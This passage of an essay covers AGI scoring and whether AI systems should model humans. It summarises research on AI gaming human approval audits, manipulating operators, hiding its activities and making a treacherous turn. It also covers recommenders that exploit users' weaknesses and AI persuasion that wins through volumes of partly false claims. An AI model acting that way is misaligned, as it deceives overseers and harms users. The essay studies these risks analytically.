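| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
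| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90 and still be unable to store new memories, so they recommend reporting the score for every domain.

Social ability has no domain of its own. *Theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, is worth 2 points under reasoning. In one sample question, Mary picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps in a shop and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got both points. Hendrycks and colleagues also count some empathy under common sense, and recognising facial expressions under vision.

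The test closest to Ruth's problem, in the memory domain, checks whether a system keeps applying a user's preferences and corrections over time without a reminder. This test and two others are worth 4 points together, and GPT-5 got none of them. By this measure, GPT-5 could not learn over several months that Ruth hates early calls, even though it could work out what Mary believes about the crisps.

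The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only. Later statements about the score are forecasts or guesses. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's 32 co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The same article says that lasting memory needs a breakthrough, while the other gaps need only ordinary engineering. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but still below 100. He also doubts that 100 would be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

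### Averages that punish a zero

Averaging scores across domains lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 for scheduling, 0.9 for operating the booking sites and 0 for understanding its user. Its arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6, the same as for a planner that scores 0.6 on all three.

The *geometric* mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, here the cube root. The first planner gets the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is 0, while the second still gets 0.6. If the first planner's understanding score rises from 0 to 0.3, its arithmetic mean rises only to 0.7, but its geometric mean rises to about 0.62.

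Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so a score should not let mathematics pay for missing memory. He uses a family of averages that includes both means:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the s are the n domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

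GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be exactly 0. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a millionth to keep the formula usable. With one zero among ten domains, a replacement a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% to about 8%, so the exact figure depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to GPT-5.

Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test in Chollet's series. This is weak support because the two percentages are on different scales. But his general objection is sound, because anyone who chooses an average is also deciding whether a planner's great skill with calendars can make up for not understanding Ruth.

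### Human tests taken by machines

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the CHC-based score, Chollet's measure and a Google DeepMind scheme that grades how well and how widely a system performs are three different quantities, not three estimates of one. It is also unclear whether the CHC-based score measures the same thing in people and machines, and averaging the scores differently cannot settle this. Decades of research have shown what intelligence tests measure in people, but not that they measure the same abilities in machines (*construct validity*) or that a person and a machine with equal scores have equal ability (*measurement invariance*). *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* hypothesizes that scores on such tests correlate only weakly with how well language models actually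 perform. For example, asking a person to repeat ten digits tests how much they can hold in mind, but a language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so its task is closer to copying.

Khoja and Hiscott describe results that fit this objection. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning with patterns, leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles are described in words instead of shown as pictures. Their scores also drop sharply when a puzzle from Chollet's first test is enlarged without changing its logic, a difference a person would hardly notice. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models reason well but have trouble processing images, which they consider easier to fix. If they are right, these models' scores on a human reasoning test partly reflect how well they process images.

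The correlations between abilities may not carry over either. Krakauer treated 39 language models as if they were people taking a set of tests. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than g does in people. This is partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and because models train on much of the same text. Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The share was 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to specialise in long chains of reasoning. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a change.

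How much this matters depends on what the designer wants from the test. Ruth has a problem if a planner keeps forgetting her corrections, whether or not a psychologist would call that a memory deficit. The list of ten domains is still a useful checklist of things to test, but it is much less useful for predicting how a system will do on untested tasks, which g helps psychologists do with people.

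### Outperforming people with an uneven profile

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything. The computer scientist Ed Felten disagreed in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that playing centre field in baseball also takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is better at it than he is because they are better at every one of those skills. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than people by surpassing them in every dimension of intelligence.

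A machine that surpassed humans on every ability would score higher overall with any weights and with any of Fourati's averages. The choice of scoring method matters only while machines lead on some abilities and trail on others, and Felten expects that period to last quite a while. A reader objected that people know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. This makes it harder to tell when a machine has surpassed humans on every ability, but it doesn't make that outcome less likely.

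Armstrong, who defended the orthogonality thesis, questions whether general intelligence is a single thing. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he calls g, the general intelligence factor, a misnomer because it refers to the correlation between human abilities and does not show that people are good at everything. Most people, for example, would be hopeless at predicting what a random, complicated computer program does. He adds in the discussion that the correlation need not exist in AIs.

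He illustrates the danger with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three, so a serious weakness anywhere reduces it a lot. He then supposes that three systems take equal effort to build:

- 10, 10 and 10, with a power of 1,000
- 20, 20 and 5, with a power of 2,000
- 100, 5 and 5, with a power of 2,500

The system with the most uneven scores is also the most powerful. Multiplying the scores ranks systems in the same order as taking their geometric mean, so the geometric mean can rank a very uneven system first even though it penalizes unevenness.

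One reader gave a reason to doubt Armstrong's assumption of equal effort. People can become chemical engineers or programmers, although they did not evolve to do either job. This suggests that building a generalist and letting it specialise works rather well. Armstrong agreed that some general ability had clearly served people well, and he still considered truly general systems the biggest worry. His example shows only that the first dangerous system may not be truly general.

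If the 100 in his third system is for social ability, the system would, as one reader pointed out, be very good at manipulating people and gaining power but stupid about what to do next. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise that an AI can be dangerous without being general. They define separate categories for AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and say that some of these types could arrive before AGI, so someone who watched only the total AGI score might miss them.

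### Wisdom as a design aim

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) think that current systems lack wisdom more than intelligence. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, such as those where the values at stake have no common scale or where nobody can list the possible outcomes. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

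Such a person uses strategies on two levels. *Object-level* strategies, such as rules of thumb ("put family first") and stories about how events might unfold, deal with the problem itself. Metacognition means monitoring and managing one's own thinking, and *metacognitive* strategies manage the object-level ones. They are needed because a rule of thumb may require missing information, contradict another rule or stop working when circumstances change.

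Ruth's planner would benefit from all of these abilities. It would notice that it had the restaurant but not the time, and ask her. If one rule told it to clear the list and another to keep evenings free, it would have a way to choose between them. Before sending the timetable, it would check whether the week looked absurd. In the test by Ning and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 often failed to ask for details that only the user knew.

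Johnson and colleagues expect metacognition to make systems more reliable in new situations, better at explaining themselves, more cooperative and safer. For example, a surgical robot with well-calibrated confidence could recognise when it was most likely to fail. These predictions rest largely on research about people, but current models do have weak metacognition. Todd's 2026 list of things that leading models do worse than almost all people includes knowing how confident they are in a statement.

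A wise machine would not necessarily think like a wise person. Many human habits of thought save mental effort, and a machine with plenty of computing power may need them less. But computing power costs money, and simple rules often work well when information is missing. Johnson and colleagues leave the question open.

Some theories of wisdom mention values. Sternberg's balance theory, for example, requires a wise person to use knowledge and skill for the common good. Other theories list only habits of reasoning, such as humility and looking at a problem from several viewpoints. Johnson and colleagues' plans for AI concentrate on metacognition, which doesn't require good aims and can also help a swindler recognize what he still needs to find out about his victim.

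The same limit applies to the planner's final check. The planner needs a standard to judge whether a week is absurd, and if that standard is the number of items done, it will rate five full evenings as excellent. Metacognition could help with a badly chosen goal if the planner could doubt that the item count is what Ruth wants. But its designer would have to make it treat the count as evidence about her wishes, which better memory or self-knowledge wouldn't automatically do.

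### Machines that reason as their users do

Keswani and colleagues want the field to be able to build systems that reason as a particular user would if given enough time and information, and that explain this reasoning truthfully. This is a more specific goal than wisdom. In their survey, 86.6% of respondents could imagine situations in which they would prefer human-like reasoning to an equally accurate alternative.

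They asked in more detail about self-driving cars and the allocation of donor kidneys. Most respondents considered accuracy essential. Over a quarter also found it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter found this very desirable. When respondents ranked systems, they put an easily understood one that reasoned like a human above an equally clear one that reasoned like a machine, even if users could adjust only the machine-like one.

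More than half of the respondents also wanted the system to correct systematic errors and biases. Many of them therefore seem to want a copy of their reasoning without its mistakes, which requires a designer to decide which parts are mistakes.

Keswani and colleagues say that current methods don't produce such copies. Researchers who model moral choices often assume that people add up weighted factors, but in interviews many people described rules with thresholds. Suppose one doctor gives each kidney patient points for age and for time on the waiting list, while another first rules out everyone above a certain age. The two doctors may choose the same patient in most cases and still disagree about a healthy 75-year-old. The reasons language models give also often don't match the computation that produced the answer, so a user can't check whether the model reasons as she does.

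Trusting an AI because its reasoning is familiar also carries a risk. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. That trust is useful if the AI is right, but a familiar explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

A faithful copy of a doctor's reasoning about kidneys would contain values, unlike an ability score, because it would include which facts she considers and how much weight she gives each. These values would be her own, including any prejudices. Researchers would have to learn them by studying her decisions, because no list of human abilities contains them.

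### What an ability profile says about values

A designer can use a broad profile to learn whether a system is able to find out what people value, but not whether it will act on what it finds.

Suppose two planners have the same profile, with full marks for theory of mind and for remembering preferences. Both can predict that Ruth will resent a week without a free evening. One leaves Thursday open. The other earns a point for each item done, so it fills every evening and sends her the timetable late at night, when she is too tired to object. Both would answer every question about Mary and the crisps correctly and get the same AGI score.

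The profile still contains information that a single narrow score leaves out. A planner that has to interpret Ruth's unstated wishes will fail if it can't remember her corrections, however good its goal is. The designer can see that weakness in the profile, but would struggle to find it in Legg and Hutter's sum, which covers countless other environments. A high mark for understanding people is harder to interpret, because that ability makes a well-directed planner more helpful and a badly directed one more dangerous.

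Systems that understand people well might also have better goals on average, just as people with large vocabularies tend to be good at rotating shapes. But Spearman found his correlations by testing people, and nobody could have deduced them from the definition of vocabulary. Finding out whether understanding and good goals go together in machines would also require testing what the machines do, especially when they can identify what someone wants but would gain more by ignoring it.

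## Deciding whether the system should model people at all

A planner with the wrong goal is more dangerous if it understands people, so a designer who isn't sure the goal is right could try to build a system that knows as little about people as possible. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for this in 2019 in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Nearly all practical safety research at the time relied on human models, and they wanted more work on designs that don't.

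Their argument depends on the difference between what people would want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after reading it for ten minutes. A model of humans captures the procedures, which are only a stand-in for what people would want.

### A transit system for a new city

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who use an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. The engineers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AGI is safe. They first run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with data about a made-up city, and then with data about stranger cities to test it in unfamiliar conditions. Each time, the design looks reasonable and the AGI provides arguments and figures in its favour. The engineers must then decide whether to run the AGI on the real city and build its design.

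How well the engineers' approval indicates a good design depends on what the system models. If it models tunnels and traffic but not what engineers like to see, a design probably looks good because it is good. If it also models human approval, the design may look good because the system has learned what wins approval. The design that wins approval is usually also the one the city needs. Where the two differ, the system will tend to produce the one that wins approval, because the engineers judge by eye and have no separate measure of what the city needs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody aims at it.

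Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the engineers approve 90% of good designs, whichever system produced them.

| System | Designs that are good | Bad designs that win approval | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 60% | 20% | 87% |
| Human model | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| No human model, worse designs | 30% | 20% | 66% |

Of the 100 designs in the top row, the engineers approve 54 of the 60 good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones, so 54 of the 62 approved designs are good. In the second row they approve 32 bad designs, so their approval provides almost no information about whether a design is good.

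Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human models make it harder to audit a system independently. They explain this using *mutual information*, which is how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more a system's output reflects its inspectors' judgment, the less useful that judgment is as a check. Similarly, an exam is a worse measure of how well a student knows the subject if the student prepared from past papers instead of the textbook.

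Even without a human model, a system may end up with flaws its engineers can't see, because they will reject each design in which they see a flaw, change the system and try again, over many rounds. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure in a system with a human model, because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim at approval every time it searches for a design.

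A system that knows nothing about people may not know that passengers hate changing trains, and so may produce fewer good designs. The argument assumes that this doesn't happen. The bottom row of the table shows that if the share of good designs falls from 60% to 30%, most of the advantage of the independent audit disappears. The argument also matters less where the engineers have a check that doesn't depend on their impressions, such as a simulation of passenger flows that they built themselves.

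### Errors, manipulation and threats

The second part of the case is about ordinary mistakes. A correct theory of safe AI doesn't help much if programmers implement it badly, and Kumar and Garrabrant think a faulty system is more dangerous the more it knows about human preferences.

The simplest fault is a sign error, which makes a system minimise what it should maximise. With this fault, a planner that only counts finished items would leave Ruth's list undone, while one with an accurate model of what she values would give her the worst week it could devise. If a very powerful system escaped its intended limits, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer it to pursue something abstract, like solving puzzles.

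Modelling people also raises the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model would help a system predict what people overlook and how they react, making it easier to hide its activities, break into a secure network or win over its operators. "Thoughts on Human Models" argues that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

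A less obvious risk is blackmail. If an AI's goal is to promote human values and it has an accurate record of them, anyone who wants something from the AI can threaten to do what people dread most. A blackmailer has no reason to threaten people to influence a system whose only goal is to solve puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative worries. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, in which case running or deleting it could be wrong. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". And because people plan and pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that plan and pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to raise this second risk only slightly.

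All these points concern how bad an error would be. They don't show that systems with human models make errors more often, and a designer who leaves out the human model may make more mistakes in specifying what the system should do.

### What the designer gives up

Kumar and Garrabrant concede this. Without a human model in the system, somebody has to turn each useful task into a specification that doesn't refer to people, and explicit specifications usually omit things that people care about. This is largely why researchers turned to learning from human judgments. Even an AI that perfectly solves a self-contained problem, such as proving any theorem or manufacturing anything atom by atom, doesn't by itself bring about a good future, because its owners still have to decide what to do with it.

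The tasks also contain information about people. The task of designing a transit system is hard to describe without describing its passengers. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it.

Avoiding models of people may also limit a system's performance. Some human ways of thinking may be worth copying because they work, and it may be impossible to copy them without also copying information about what people want. A developer who refuses to copy them could fall behind one who does.

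Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive. They thought a designer should decide early whether a project needs a human model, because it should have a very good one if it does and none otherwise. For projects without a human model, they listed safety methods that don't depend on understanding people, such as limits on side effects, containment, and agents that don't resist interruption.

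### Shah's replies

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of a discussion between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubts that the approach is promising. Shah treated human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought a system's place on that scale depends mainly on its task and less on how it is trained. For example, a physics system will learn little about people even if people train it, while a sales system will learn a lot about them regardless of the training method.

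Garrabrant replied that the method matters if people judge how the system reasons as well as what it concludes, as in *iterated distillation and amplification*, where a system learns from human experts who work with AI helpers. An expert who comments on each step of a calculation reveals how experts think and what they find convincing. Shah accepted this point, which he said he hadn't appreciated before the conversation. Using figures he admitted were made up, he guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% in a marketing system.

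Garrabrant had also changed his main reason since 2019, which had been that a system that models people might slip into manipulating them. He now saw no hope that an overseer could tell whether a machine was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. But he thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a machine thinking about physics from one thinking about people, which would at least make it possible to check compliance with a ban on all thinking about people.

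Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder to draw but was much more optimistic about drawing it. He also pointed out that if the ban stops people from commenting on a system's reasoning, the system has to discover how to reason by something like trial and error, and could end up thinking in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this is a risk too, but was not sure which of the two risks was greater. He argued that researchers should work on both because he found none of the existing plans satisfactory.

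Shah and Garrabrant came closest to agreement on systems somewhat more capable than people. Shah mostly accepted that such a system, if it knew only science, would struggle to carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. He was far more worried about much more capable systems, because a system with goals has reason to want resources and therefore to study the outside world. It would find people there and might learn about them very fast, and nobody would have trained it to care what they want. Garrabrant answered that he wanted to use such systems only long enough to make something safer possible.

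Overall, Shah judged the approach with human feedback to be more than a hundred times as likely to work. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, a change that requires no new theory.

Shah is right that an assistant like Ruth's needs to know about people no matter how its designer trains it. But his optimism about oversight and Garrabrant's pessimism are both forecasts. They would disagree less if researchers showed that they could reliably detect manipulation inside a system that models people well.

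### Knowing what people value and knowing their weaknesses

The term "human model" covers both what a person enjoys and how they can be tricked. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) separates the two in a simulation of a video recommender. Each day the recommender chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user and scores a point if the user watches to the end.

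Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video. Five concern things people may value, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks, such as cliffhangers. Ten matching numbers describe what the user likes and which tricks work on her. Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and the user on the five values, and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance on the five tricks. The probability that she watches the whole video is

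$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

so a close match on tricks raises it exactly as much as a close match on values. Her benefit from watching is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², which depends on values alone. Zero stands for whatever she would have done instead. Two invented videos show how the two quantities come apart:

| Video | Δ<sub>R</sub>² | Δ<sub>p</sub>² | Chance of watching | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
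| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 58% | +5 |
| Serial with cliffhangers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 82% | −5 |

A recommender that wants full views chooses the serial.

Gorman and Armstrong compared five recommenders. The first is given no information about the user, the second is given her values, the third her weaknesses, and the fourth both. All four choose the video she is most likely to finish, and they infer whatever they weren't given from what she watches. The fifth, which Gorman and Armstrong call aligned, chooses the video that best suits her values. They averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

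The recommender with information about both got users to finish about 77% of its videos. The one with no information about either began below 40% and improved. The two with partial information fell in between and did equally well. Users finished only about 46% of the aligned recommender's videos, but they gained around 3 points, while users of the fully informed recommender lost around 2.4.

All four recommenders that pursued views left users worse off than doing something else would have. The one given only users' values did the least harm at first and became more harmful as it learned which tricks worked. The one given only their weaknesses did the most harm at first and became less harmful. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving an AI knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it knowledge of their values, however powerful the AI is. An AI given only people's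 values has to offer them something they value to achieve its goal, while one given only their weaknesses can only exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that AI learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour.

A toy model of this kind can test whether a chain of reasoning is consistent and reveal consequences that aren't obvious, such as the recommender becoming worse for the user as it learns more about her. It can't show how harmful real recommenders are. The ranking of the two kinds of knowledge follows almost directly from the assumption that tricks affect how much the user watches but never how much she benefits. The equal viewing figures follow from treating values and tricks symmetrically. The −2.4 is negative because of where the scale puts zero, so if the user's alternatives were worth a few points less, the same recommendations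 would count as a gain. Gorman and Armstrong mention a field study in which people clicked on links because they couldn't find what they wanted, which shows that engagement and benefit do diverge in practice, but not by how much.

The model gives stronger support to the claim that a system's goals affect whether it helps or harms the user. The second recommender and the aligned one both know the user's values, but the second recommender harms her and the aligned one helps her.

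The recommendation to learn values directly is also harder to follow in practice than in the model. Gorman and Armstrong classify cliffhangers as tricks, but some viewers may love them, and a real designer has to find out which features are tricks. They acknowledge that behaviour alone can't settle this. Telling whether Ruth skips the gym because she dislikes it or because she is tired requires knowing something about tiredness, which is the dangerous kind of knowledge.

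### How well machines already persuade

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote about manipulation before anyone could measure it in capable systems. The best recent measurements concern persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was an AI or a human, assigned at random, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

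The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
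|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Its replies normally ran to 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own figures, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

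The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across all groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

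These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the attitudes of people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, so the results may not carry over to a doctor and a patient, or to Ruth and her sister. A change in people's opinions also doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by much of the same team, reports that AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that its effects on attitudes and on actions were not correlated.

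It is less clear that this ability depends on a detailed model of the person being persuaded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual, but they also made the models less accurate. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), reports mixed results for tailored messages. In one experiment, messages that used up to nine facts about the recipient did no better than a good general message, while other studies found gains, some small. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful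 listening were no more persuasive than those who said they had relied on facts.

So withholding Ruth's personal details from an assistant would do little to stop it from persuading her. That doesn't refute Kumar and Garrabrant, because every model in these experiments had learned about people in general from human writing. The experimenters also told the models to persuade, so the results don't show what the models do unasked.

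The results strengthen the argument about audits. An AI may give engineers dozens of claims in favour of a transit plan within minutes, and the experiments suggest that the number of claims could persuade them even if many are false. The results also suggest a way to reduce this risk without restricting what the system knows. An AI loses much of its advantage when it has to give short answers slowly, so the engineers could limit how much it writes to them and test its claims separately.

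### Where the option remains

In 2019, when they could still hope to influence how AI would develop, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to acquire human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers of the leading systems chose human text. Shah had expected this, because learning reasoning from people is much easier than discovering it from scratch. When a reader of the 2021 discussion asked why companies would give up whatever works fastest and costs least, Shah replied that he and Garrabrant knew about these incentives and had left them out.

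Developers can remove material from a model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out documents on dangerous biology produced models that lacked this knowledge and resisted later tampering. Filtering worked less well on behaviour. Researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, even after safety training, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

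Knowledge of people probably resembles the second case more than the first. Biological weapons are the subject of a limited set of documents, but novels, emails, reviews and arguments all show how people think. A filter that removed all of that would leave very little to train on. Developers filter data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information among the things the model's developers removed or redacted. Such a filter can keep a model from learning someone's address, but the model will still learn that people agree to things more readily when they are tired.

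In practice, a general assistant therefore can't avoid modelling people. Ruth's planner has to work out what "the usual place" means, and the language model inside it has already learned a great deal about people. One reader of the discussion proposed a middle option, a system with unlimited skill at physical tasks but the social understanding of a five-year-old. Nobody in the discussion explained how to keep the system's social understanding at that level, and training it on ordinary text would not do so.

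The option remains for tasks that meet three conditions:

- Somebody can state the goal without describing what people want.
- A program or an experiment can check the result.
- The system can learn from something other than records of human behaviour.

A program can learn board games such as Go without modeling people, by playing against itself. Many problems in mathematics, such as solving equations, don't require a model of people either, because a computer can verify the answer. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful to science without modeling people. Such a system should also have no open access to the outside world, because Shah warned that a capable one could learn about people there.

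The transit system qualifies only in part. A program with no human model can work out the fastest timetable for a given set of tracks and journeys, and engineers can test its answer with a stopwatch. Other questions are about human behaviour, such as how many people will take the bus and whether they prefer shorter waits or fewer changes. A designer could give those questions to a separate system or to the residents. The timetable program would then be unable to tailor its answers to please its inspectors, but somebody would still have to find out what the passengers want.

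## Listing the psychology that a model of human values needs

A designer needs some psychology to find out what passengers want from a transit system, or what one person wants from her week. A model of human values must cover why people want things, what they think is wrong, how they take each other into account, how their values change, and how they differ from one another, but it can leave out subjects such as colour vision. Psychologists know some of the necessary subjects much better than others, and each raises questions that no experiment can answer.

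### Five kinds of knowledge

A planner can use knowledge of emotion and motivation to work out why Ruth does what she does. Suppose she opens a news app forty times a day and feels worse each time. A planner that takes every opening as a sign of value will set aside an hour a day for news. But people don't always enjoy what they seek out, because wanting and enjoying depend partly on different brain systems. In experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped looking for food, but still showed signs of pleasure when someone put sugar in their mouths. That finding is well established, but psychologists still disagree about what an emotion is. Paul Ekman held that a few basic emotions have the same facial expressions everywhere, while Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct emotions from bodily feelings and learned concepts.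 A planner that infers Ruth's mood from her face therefore relies on a disputed claim.

Moral judgment determines which methods people refuse to use, even for a good result. The planner could free Ruth's Tuesday by falsely telling her colleagues that she is ill. If its model of her values covers only outcomes, it may recommend this, since the list gets shorter and nobody suffers much. Most people don't judge by outcomes alone. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, most say they would switch it to a track where it kills one, but far fewer say they would push a man in front of it to save the five. Researchers have found this pattern in many countries and still disagree about the explanation. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people reason their way to moral judgments and get better at it in stages. Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that people usually judge by quick intuition first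 and find reasons afterward. If Haidt is right, the reasons Ruth gives for one judgment may not reliably predict her next one.

Without social understanding, a planner may also mistake politeness for pleasure. Ruth accepts every invitation from her team, so the planner concludes that she loves parties and finds her more of them. She goes because the others do and her absence would look rude. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between following a norm because it is convenient and caring about other people for their own sake, as a parent cares about a child. Someone who follows the norm for convenience would be glad of an excuse to stay at home. Psychologists know that most children can predict the actions of someone with a false belief by about the age of four, though they disagree about whether infants can. They are also confident that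 people adjust to what they think others do and expect, but textbooks don't describe the norms of a particular office like Ruth's.

Values also change, and a planner can cause the change. Suppose the planner never leaves Ruth a free evening and she eventually stops asking for one. If it treats her silence as satisfaction, it has mistaken resignation for a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways in which preferences change: people adapt to what is available, learn, reflect, drift, or decide to change, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it. People are bad at foreseeing such changes. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 adults, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people of all ages reported having changed a lot in the past ten years but expected to change little in the next ten. Which changes an assistant may encourage is a separate, ethical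 question, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Finally, a model that fits one group can be wrong about another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Students in rich countries typically offer 40 to 50%. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small societies, average offers ranged from about 26% to 58%. A model fitted to the students would have misjudged several of these societies. Cultural differences are well established, but psychologists know much less about how large they are, because most of their samples come from rich Western countries. Averages are also a poor guide to individuals, so the planner can't tell from where Ruth grew up whether she minds a meeting at lunchtime.

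### What a preference leaves out

Much alignment research skips these subjects and works with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes a close reading of 94 papers, most of which never define values but use preferences as a substitute. The researchers found the papers by following citations of four well-known works on training AI with human judgments, so the sample leans towards that approach and may represent the rest of the field less well.

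In this literature, a preference is a ranking of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a *thin* concept because it contains no information except that one option is better. Honesty, beauty and health are *thick* concepts, which both describe something and evaluate it. People construct many of their preferences from thick concepts, but a ranking doesn't record them. Suppose Ruth prefers the plan that leaves Thursday free. She may want to rest or to see her sister. If her sister moves abroad, only the wish to rest still supports keeping Thursday free, and a planner that stored only the ranking would have no record of which reason she had.

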